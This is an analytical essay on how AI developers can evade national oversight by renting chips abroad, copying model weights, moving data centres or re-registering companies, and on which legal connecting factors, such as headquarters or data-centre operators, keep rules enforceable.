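# Oversight regimes that bind AI systems wherever their computation runs

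## How moving abroad defeats a rule tied to a place

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) much as they oversee banks or drug makers. A law sets duties, such as testing a system before release or reporting accidents, and a regulator checks that companies carry them out. The law and the regulator belong to one state, but an AI developer can keep its company in one country, its computers in a second and its customers in a third, and can change the arrangement if one of those countries becomes inconvenient.

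In *Offshore*, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) imagined a firm that wants to use a text-generating model with no safeguards to write disinformation about a neighbouring country's election and sell it to one of the parties. The law in the firm's home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda does it instead. The holding company licenses the model from a firm in Ireland, buys training data in a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. None of the forbidden activity now takes place in the home country. Officials in Brazil, Ireland and Guernsey might each examine the lease, licence or shell company in their own jurisdiction and find nothing wrong with it.

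### What the developer needs, and where it can be

The Irish firm licenses out its AI model as a file. Current AI models are networks of simple processing units, and what a model has learned lies in the strengths of the connections between those units. Engineers store these strengths in the file as numbers, called model weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable machines can copy it and run the model.

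Developers produce the file by training the network, which means feeding it enormous numbers of examples while software adjusts the weights. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing capacity that specialised chips in data centres supply. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens every time somebody asks it a question. One answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, though a popular service gives an enormous number of answers.

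Some developers own their chips, and others rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells time on their chips. Customers use the chips over a network, which is called remote access, so a developer in one country can train a model on chips in another. A few companies dominate the rental market. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the leaders, followed by Alibaba and Tencent.

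The developer also decides how other people access the model. It can keep the weights private and answer requests over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

### Four kinds of relocation

Suppose a state requires a licence from anyone who trains a large model in a data centre on its territory. A developer can avoid this rule without relocating by renting chips abroad and sending only data and instructions across the border. An export rule that covers only shipments of chips would not apply either, because no chips are shipped.

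It can also move the chips, either by shipping its own or by having the supplier deliver new ones to a data centre in a country that doesn't require the licence. The chips pass through customs, so the home state has a chance to stop them. Once they arrive, that state's inspectors have no right to enter the data centre.

A developer can train a model at home under a licence, then copy the weights to a server abroad and run the model there, where the home country's rules on its use do not apply. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with an internet connection can do the same. Capabilities can also spread abroad without anyone moving the weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, can spread capabilities from models whose weights are private.

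A company can also re-register abroad, or set up a new company there and transfer the business to it, and its chips and engineers may stay where they were. This doesn't free it from the licensing rule, which depends on where the data centre is, but it may free it completely from a rule that applies to companies on the national register.

These moves differ greatly in speed and cost, and each changes only some of the facts of a case. A connecting factor is a fact that brings a case under a rule, such as the location of the data centre, the seat of the company or the market where the customers are. Nussbaum's firm has changed most of its connecting factors, but its owners are presumably still in their home country, and the voters are still in the neighbouring country.

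### What a state may regulate beyond its border

The obvious repair is to write the rule around a fact that the move does not change. International law leaves plenty of room for this. A state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, and lawyers recognise several bases for one. These four matter most for AI:

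- Territory. Brazil may regulate a data centre in Brazil, whoever rents it.
- Nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere, as the United States does when it forbids American businesses to bribe foreign officials.
- Effects. A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, as many do when foreign companies distort competition in their markets.
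- Protection of the state. A state may punish foreigners abroad for acts against its security or a few other basic interests, such as counterfeiting its currency.

Nationality is probably the most useful basis for jurisdiction over compute, because companies run so many data centres outside their home countries. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, which accounted for 48% of the investment. The estimate is rough because the researchers worked from public announcements, used investment as a proxy for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for about half the projects. Even so, the United States could claim jurisdiction over a good deal of compute abroad, and a state that builds a data centre to secure its independence may find that another government has a legal claim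 on the operator.

Effects and protection look like weaker bases for jurisdiction over AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law, extends the effects basis to conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect inside the state. Election disinformation fits that well, but the claim then belongs to the neighbour holding the election, not the firm's home state. A reckless training run fits badly because it has harmed nobody yet and the developer intends no harm. The protective principle is similarly limited. H2O's *Protective Principle*, part of an open legal casebook, describes it as covering conduct "directed against" the state, such as espionage, certain acts of terrorism and the falsifying of official documents. A company that trains a dangerous model for profit is not directing it against anyone. A state could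 argue for a wider reading, but territory or nationality would be a safer basis for a rule meant to prevent accidents.

Claims on these bases overlap all the time, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which state's claim takes priority. The *Restatement (Third)* required states to weigh their own interests against those of other states, but its successor dropped the requirement because, as the Transnational Litigation Blog explains, state practice did not support it. A developer can therefore owe duties to the states where the chips are, where it has its headquarters and where its users live, and those duties may conflict.

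Domestic law sets tighter limits than international law. American courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that, without such an indication, the relevant conduct must take place in the United States. An American AI statute that does not mention foreign data centres would therefore probably not cover a training run in one, even if international law would have allowed Congress to cover it. Congress can avoid this gap by stating that the statute applies abroad. American employment discrimination law, for example, expressly protects US citizens who work abroad and exempts foreign employers only if no American company controls them, so an American firm cannot escape the law just by setting up a foreign subsidiary.

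### Making a rule and making it stick

All of this concerns the power to prescribe, which is a state's authority to make rules about conduct abroad. Its power to enforce those rules by compelling people there to obey is separate and usually much more limited. For example, the United Kingdom prescribes when its Online Safety Act places duties on a foreign website with British users, and it enforces when bailiffs seize that website's property in Britain.

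Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) shows how a law can apply to a company abroad and still be hard to enforce. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, regulates more than 100,000 companies, many of them entirely outside the UK. It can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Collecting from a company with British assets is fairly straightforward. If a company has none, Ofcom has to find people and property in another country, and success can depend on whether a court there recognises a British judgment. Some firms have deliberately made this harder, for instance by incorporating in places where companies have to register little information. After Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £520,000, the forum said it would not comply and mocked the regulator with a cartoon hamster, according to Figueiredo's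 *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster* (2026).

The same gap appears in the case of Clearview AI, an American AI company that has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells face searches to police forces. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. In October 2025 a tribunal held that British data law covers companies that monitor the behaviour of UK residents, wherever those companies are, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026) announced the hearing for the week of 19 October 2026, so the parties were still arguing about the power to prescribe more than four years after the fine.

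European Union regulators have trouble enforcing their law against a company that has nothing to lose in Europe. Solomon's investigation, *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), found that they had fined Clearview roughly €100 million and collected none of it. The company appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and it denies that EU law applies to it. Greek diplomats tried to serve the papers through their consulate in New York, but nobody came to receive them. The United States, like many countries, does not treat a foreign regulator's fine as binding. Experts who spoke to Solomon said the same European law has worked against Google, Amazon and Meta because those companies have an established presence in the EU.

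Some authorities and privacy groups have looked for other ways to enforce the rules. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties themselves for using Clearview, and the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its executives, as CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports.

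### The comparison with offshore finance

Nussbaum worried that firms would choose their location to become as hard to reach as Clearview, which had not moved to escape anyone. His model was offshore finance, where a trust in Liechtenstein can own a company in Jersey that controls further companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami. All of it can belong to one oligarch whom no tax authority can reach. Nussbaum argued that AI has the features that make this possible: it moves about as fast as money, its assets are hard to find or seize across borders, investigators need help from several countries at once, and states compete for the business by offering lighter rules.

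In June 2023, Nussbaum forecast what would follow if countries began to regulate AI effectively. He acknowledged that the best systems then belonged to large firms with a lot to lose from irresponsible behaviour, but he expected smaller and cheaper models to reach less careful people.

Something like it has since turned up among small consumer services. PimEyes, a face-search service, claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize while the Hamburg data protection authority spent more than five years deciding a single complaint. The authority assumed that PimEyes had acted unlawfully but only sent it an information letter, on the ground that the company is now in Dubai and does not answer. This account comes from noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, and noyb is suing the authority over the matter, so it is one side's version. In the United States, a New Jersey teenager is suing over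 ClothOff, a tool that makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs. Indicator reported that her complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk. Neither case is much evidence that a company training the largest models would move abroad.

The comparison also has a weakness. The oligarch's chain of companies ends at a yacht and a flat, while the AI developer's ends at a data centre in Brazil. Ownership can pass through any number of jurisdictions on paper, but the machines are in one country, which can send an inspector. Nussbaum partly answered this objection with the example of merchant ships, which are huge and easy to track, but whose owners still avoid strict rules by registering them in Panama or Liberia. Knowing where a ship or data centre is does little to help if the state with authority over it is unwilling to use that authority.

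### Which rules still bind

When firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, regulators call it regulatory arbitrage. Bengio and colleagues list it among the problems that countries will find harder to address without strong international coordination, alongside harms that spill across borders and the uneven capacity of national regulators. They also note that coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try out different rules or fit them to their own circumstances, and can mean long negotiations between governments with different priorities. They leave open where coordination is needed and what form it should take.

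Given those drawbacks, it matters how much one state, or a few, can achieve before every state agrees. A few might achieve a lot, because leading developers are concentrated in a few countries. By the count that Bengio and colleagues cite, 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. But that depends on which rules still bind after the workload, the chips, the weights or the company has moved abroad. To bind, a rule must still apply to the developer, and some state must be able to enforce it through a person, an asset or a supplier within its reach. The licence for domestic data centres fails as soon as the developer rents chips elsewhere. A duty that applies to the company wherever it trains survives that move, but may fail if the company re-registers abroad.

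## Working out what can move, how fast and at what cost

A rule has to keep working after the moves that developers can realistically make. Copying a model abroad takes minutes, but rebuilding a leading developer's data centres there would take years.

### Copying the weights

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would fill a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) if each parameter took up one byte. A network link that carries 10 billion bits per second would copy the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and the developer would still have the original. Sending that much data out of a cloud provider's network costs around $100 at usual list prices.

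Running the copy requires chips at the destination, but one server may be enough. A server with eight B300 chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, so the file fits. A small team could use the copied model immediately, but a large business serving millions of customers abroad would need many more chips.

The transfer is also hard to spot, since one terabyte is small compared with the ordinary traffic of a large data centre. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, expects officials to notice afterwards, because a highly capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. By then the weights have already left, and noticing helps much less against a group that keeps the copy to itself than against a company that sells the model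 openly.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer that wants to train a model abroad also has to get its data there. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asia Times retold. They do not appear to have broken any law. American export controls stopped suppliers from shipping the best chips to China, but until November 2026 the controls allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries.

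Two large Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, also trained models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips leased from non-Chinese operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, or $80,000 a chip over the contract. It also found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A customer can therefore rent a few hundred servers quickly, but may have to commit to a location for years to get tens of thousands of chips.

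Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.03 million were accessed remotely. That is more than Chinese companies had obtained from domestic chipmakers, and more than twice either the amount they had smuggled in or the amount they had bought legally from foreign suppliers.

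The figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk's analyst guessed a range for each known overseas cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew at random from those ranges, which gave a result of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who worked from what Chinese models need instead of counting chips, also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million, but he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a range of 670,000 to 9 million and thought the low end more likely. Her upper figure is all the compute available to rent, so it is more a ceiling than an estimate.

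The ranges are this wide because only the cloud providers know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer. If a regulator can't see customer records, renting compute is the least visible way to move a large training run.

Chinese developers can probably use the overseas chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with one another constantly, but if they are all in one Malaysian building, the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that such runs are possible.

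Moonshot AI's search for chips shows how fast a workload can change countries. In July 2026 the Beijing developer released its Kimi K3 model, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, then accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies, and Kratsios called Moonshot's conduct a breach of American export rules. Acquiring the servers may well have been a breach, but renting time on servers owned by someone else was legal then, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Within days of the accusation, American export control officials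 began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented such access.

By early November, Moonshot was reportedly also seeking Nvidia chips through small European cloud companies, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Days later, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a contract for 32 servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. The company then dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That same week, the United States announced a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote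 Access* (2026). So a rule can change where a developer rents, at least briefly and in one case. But in under six months, reports had linked Moonshot to rented chips, or attempts to rent them, in Thailand, Europe, Indonesia and China.

### Moving the data centres

The leading American developers use far more compute than this. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

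Moving that fleet would require 1.9 gigawatts of power elsewhere, and the chips could not train models or serve customers in transit. The decision to move it would not be OpenAI's, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A developer could give up its American leases and rent abroad, but only if a provider there had enough capacity available.

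Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats as consistent with smuggling. But the median estimate for the whole trade, which involves many buyers and sellers, is less than 40% of what OpenAI alone was using, so Redwood Research is surely right that a leading developer could not move its chips abroad in secret.

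It is harder to establish where the world's AI chips are now than who owns them. Chinese companies own about 5% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. King attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to American cloud providers, although her total seems to include some buyers whom Epoch AI groups together as "other". Redwood Research looked for figures on where each leading developer's compute is located and found no good ones.

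The best map of where AI chips are located is old. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked what six large cloud providers offered in October 2023. They found AI chips in 101 cloud regions (clusters of neighbouring data centres) across 30 countries. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and eight of those were in the United States. The researchers could not see how many chips each region held, and companies have since built a great deal in Southeast Asia. The pattern probably still matters for a regulator, though. Many countries had chips good enough to run a model, but few had the newest ones in quantity, so a developer would have found it easier to change where a model runs than where it is trained.

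### Splitting a training run, or sending it into orbit

A developer that cannot find one huge site abroad might use several smaller ones, but exchanging data between them can slow training. In ordinary training, each step takes seconds: all the chips work out how the weights should change, then pool their results before starting the next step. If two sites had to exchange one terabyte of changes after every step over the 10-gigabit link from the earlier example, each exchange would take 13 minutes, and the chips would be idle almost all the time.

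Faster links help, and by 2023 Google had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres. The sites can also exchange results less often. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips trained separately and pooled their results only once every 500 steps. If a step took ten seconds, 500 steps would take 83 minutes and the exchange another 13, a tolerable delay. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That model was a hundredth the size of the one in the example and was trained on about a hundred chips, so it is weak evidence about the largest runs.

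Splitting a run across sites can keep each site below a size that would attract a regulator's attention, or put the sites under different regulators. It doesn't reduce the total number of chips or the power they need.

Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, outside any country's territory, mainly for the solar power. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

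Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Only a launching state can register a satellite, but a state counts as one if it procures the launch or if the rocket leaves from its territory or facility. If several states qualify, they agree among themselves which one registers it. A company could therefore try to register its orbital data centre in a lenient state, much as shipowners register ships in Panama. The company would have trouble hiding the launch, and the United States could refuse to license a launch from Florida, but inspectors could not visit the data centre once it was in orbit.

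### Moving the company

A company can change its legal seat fairly quickly. The best recent example is Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding. After an American venture capital firm led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Its parent company re-incorporated there, which avoided American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In late December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

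The Chinese government opened an investigation shortly after Meta announced its purchase of Manus, and the country's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, later ordered Meta to undo the deal. Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law (ChinaTechNews.com, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). But from the beginning of June 2026, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it was independent again and said it would delete the data its users had generated since the sale.

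Manus escaped the American restriction, which depended on where the company came from, by moving to Singapore on paper and largely in practice. China still treated the company's technology and people as its concern after the move. But the Chinese state acted only when an American buyer appeared, so the case provides little evidence about whether it would have stopped Manus from simply operating in Singapore. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal of the acquisition rare.

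### Whether a leading developer could leave the United States

In early 2026, the American defence secretary announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts. Some Europeans suggested inviting the company to Europe, but Leicht told them to drop the idea in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into use on a campus that draws 2.2 gigawatts, while EuroHPC, the European Union's public supercomputing programme, had about 57,000 AI chips in total. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had only reached the memorandum stage, and the EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028. Leicht added that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was unlikely to give up a New York listing for a later one on a smaller exchange.

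Redwood Research asked instead what the American government could do, and found that it could do plenty without asking Congress:

- Export controls already cover AI chips, and shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The president can tighten these controls at will.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research reads this as covering money, equipment and weights.
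- A company that abandoned its American assets and started again would need new chips, whose manufacturers depend on American equipment and software. It would also need a bank, and every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States.

Executives of a company that broke these rules could face prison, and any cloud provider or shipping firm that helped would also be at risk. Redwood Research concludes that leading developers are likely to stay for the foreseeable future, even if they come to strongly dislike the government.

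This is convincing for a sudden, complete departure. Leicht somewhat exaggerates the gap by comparing one company's private supply with Europe's public supercomputers and leaving out private European data centres. But Richardson and colleagues found that American firms run many of the private data centres outside the United States, so a developer that rented from those firms would still depend on companies under American authority.

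Both arguments depend on a government wanting to stop the move. The American record on compute is mixed. According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department shelved its own draft rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The government has also rescinded a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring money to American companies and a developer's departure would not. That seems fair, but most of the tools on Redwood's list are available only to the United States. If its largest developer wanted to leave, a British or Singaporean regulator could not threaten to cut the company off from chips and dollar banking.

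A gradual move is harder to rule out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025. A developer that kept growing at this rate, froze its American capacity and placed everything new abroad would have three quarters of its compute abroad after a year, without moving any chips out of American data centres. The need for power and export licences would make that pace unrealistic, but a slower move is possible because developers have to build new capacity somewhere. Redwood Research expects a "substantial backlash" against gradual moves too, but spends only a couple of sentences on them. Leicht recommends a gradual move that would put a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business in allied democracies. He thinks Washington might accept this if the allies presented it as investment in American firms.

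Such a shift would weaken rules tied to American data centres long before it weakened rules tied to American companies. Most of the developer's machines would be in other countries, but its headquarters, its investors and probably its cloud providers would stay where they were.

Neither argument applies to smaller firms. The 300 servers in the Malaysian case hold about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server. A company with that many chips doesn't need a gigawatt of power, and its departure would not be major news. The United States could still cut it off from banks and chips, but officials would first have to notice it and decide it was worth the effort.

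### Relocation as a lobbying argument

Companies have told governments for years that a bad decision could drive AI work abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several examples. Anthropic warned the American government in 2025 that developers might be "forced to relocate overseas" if it did not make enough energy available. OpenAI warned American officials about regulatory arbitrage, and told a British government consultation on copyright that companies choose where to train models by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

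Only Altman's remark was a threat to leave a jurisdiction over a law specifically about AI. Anthropic's warning was about electricity, and it is believable because gigawatt-scale power is scarce.

Abiri replies that oversight slows companies down much less than they claim. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, with digital regulation a minor cause. He also points out that China, the supposed refuge, has its own rules. It has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed one.

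Abiri's evidence on the benefits of regulation is weaker. Firms that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator selects the firms it admits, and they may have been more promising to begin with. Much of his other evidence comes from cars, medicines and banking, and he concedes that one American banking law raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. None of this directly measures whether AI developers relocate. He also cites a survey that comes closer, in which 43% of British technology founders told the start-up network Tech Nation that they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But Tech Nation's submission to Parliament stressed shortages of capital and talent, and founders who consider moving may not do so.

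No leading developer is known to have moved its seat or its training because of an AI safety rule. Manus was getting round investment restrictions, and the Chinese companies that rented in Southeast Asia were getting round export controls. Those rules denied them money or chips outright, which is a far heavier burden than testing a model or filing a report. But binding safety rules for the largest models are only a year or two old and still fairly light, so companies have had little reason to move. A stricter rule, such as a licence that a regulator could refuse, would give them more reason.

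Redwood Research concludes that leading American developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to leave, because the government knows it could stop them. Leicht makes a similar point about a European offer to Anthropic. A legislator can probably discount a developer's threat to move the whole company abroad, but a threat to build its next data centre in another country is far more credible. The developer can do that without breaking any law or announcing that it has left.

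## Choosing what the rule attaches to

Governments usually start with a rule about conduct on their own territory, because that is where they have inspectors, courts and police. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game between the government and the companies it regulates. Companies can comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still supplying customers in the first country. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its rule to conduct abroad. If it expects evasion to be too expensive to police, it may decide not to regulate at all.

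Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as one example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair use defence protected it, and offered the finished service in Europe as well. European copyright law did not cover the scanning because none of it happened in Europe. The researchers expect this sort of evasion to be easy for products that travel over the internet and hard for those that depend on large physical assets in the regulating country. A leading AI model fits both descriptions, since training it takes huge data centres but the result is a file that can be sent over the internet. The researchers also think that companies evade new rules fairly rarely, partly because governments can extend the rules.

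A government that extends its rule needs a connecting factor that stays the same when a company moves its computation abroad. In addition to the data centre's location, it can use the developer's headquarters, the nationality of the company that operates the data centre, or the market where the developer sells. American export law also uses the origin of the chips.

### The place of the data centre

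A state can enforce a rule about data centres on its territory using only its own officials. Inspectors can visit and police can seize the machines without a foreign court's approval. The rule still applies after re-registration, but not after the other three relocations, which move the computing out of the territory.

How much a state loses this way depends on how much compute it has. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate by the Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Such a rule in the United States would still cover a large share of computing even if some work moved abroad. Most other countries have so little compute that a leading developer could easily avoid them.

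A developer may be able to avoid a rule by moving only part of a training run abroad. Suppose a state requires a licence for any run that uses more than 10^26 operations in its data centres. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could do 0.9 × 10^26 at home and the rest abroad, and stay under the limit in both countries. The state can prevent this by counting the whole run whenever any part of it takes place within its borders.

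It can also be unclear where computing has happened. When plaintiffs sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, the company argued that the law did not apply because the conduct had occurred in the cloud, on remote servers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) recounts that the court refused to dismiss the case. The court in effect considered where the users were rather than where the servers were, since it looked at the photographs, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address.

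### The developer's headquarters

A duty on the developer applies wherever the developer trains its models, on its own chips or on rented ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI this way, but its purpose was to find a better trigger for regulation than the properties of a model, which has nothing to do with borders.

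Their main target is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer about each question. Training compute had become a worse guide to what a model can do, since the small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

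Training compute is also hard to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or compute used to generate artificial training data, and different states might decide differently. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. Some risks also do not come from any one model. For example, a developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

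Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They base their approach on banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

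A spending trigger suits a rule that has to work across borders, because a dollar spent in Malaysia can count as much as one spent in Texas. However, the sample text does not specify that spending abroad counts. It also refers to "an individual or entity" without including affiliates' spending, so a developer could split its budget among several companies and keep each below $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the splitting and reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests of banking law, and that bad faith would be conspicuous among so few firms. This is convincing within one country. If the affiliate is abroad, a court can still attribute its spending to the parent, but someone must first obtain the affiliate's accounts. The reply also does not cover a genuine sale of the business to an independent foreign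 owner.

They worry more about another objection, that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss most of the danger. They concede that they have no very good answer, but argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight because their models would show new risks first. The same limit applies to copied weights. A duty on the developer covers a copy that the developer runs abroad, but not one held by an unrelated party.

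A headquarters rule is weakest against companies that re-register abroad, especially if it covers only companies on the national register. American tax law already addresses a similar tactic. If an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent, and its old shareholders own at least 80% of that parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company unless the group does substantial business in the parent's country. An AI statute could borrow this test, which would catch a company that changed only its address, but probably not one that moved its staff and operations, as Manus largely did.

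### What American statutes cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies based on the models they train. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The definition does not mention where the training takes place, so it covers a San Francisco company that trains such a model in Malaysia.

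Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and managers do both at headquarters. In *Abitron*, the Supreme Court asked where the relevant conduct takes place. For these duties, that is California, even if the chips are in Johor. A company with no presence in California is a harder case, because California courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state.

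New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This wording covers a model trained in Malaysia once the developer offers it to New Yorkers, but not if the developer uses it only abroad.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress would have to pass the *Abitron* test as well. A federal duty to test models or report on them would probably cover an American developer's foreign training runs, because its managers would fulfil or neglect that duty in the United States. A federal licence requirement for the training run itself would need express wording to cover runs abroad.

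### The operator of the data centre

A state can also require data centre operators to keep records, check what AI developers say about their use of compute, and cut off customers who break the rules. If the operator's home state regulates it wherever it does business, a developer can't avoid these rules by renting from the same operator abroad. Re-registering the developer in another country doesn't help either, because the rules don't depend on who the customer is.

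The United States has already done this for data. The FBI wanted emails that Microsoft had stored in Europe, and an appeals court held that the company did not have to hand them over. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they keep it. Lancieri and colleagues consider this a textbook case of a government extending its rule.

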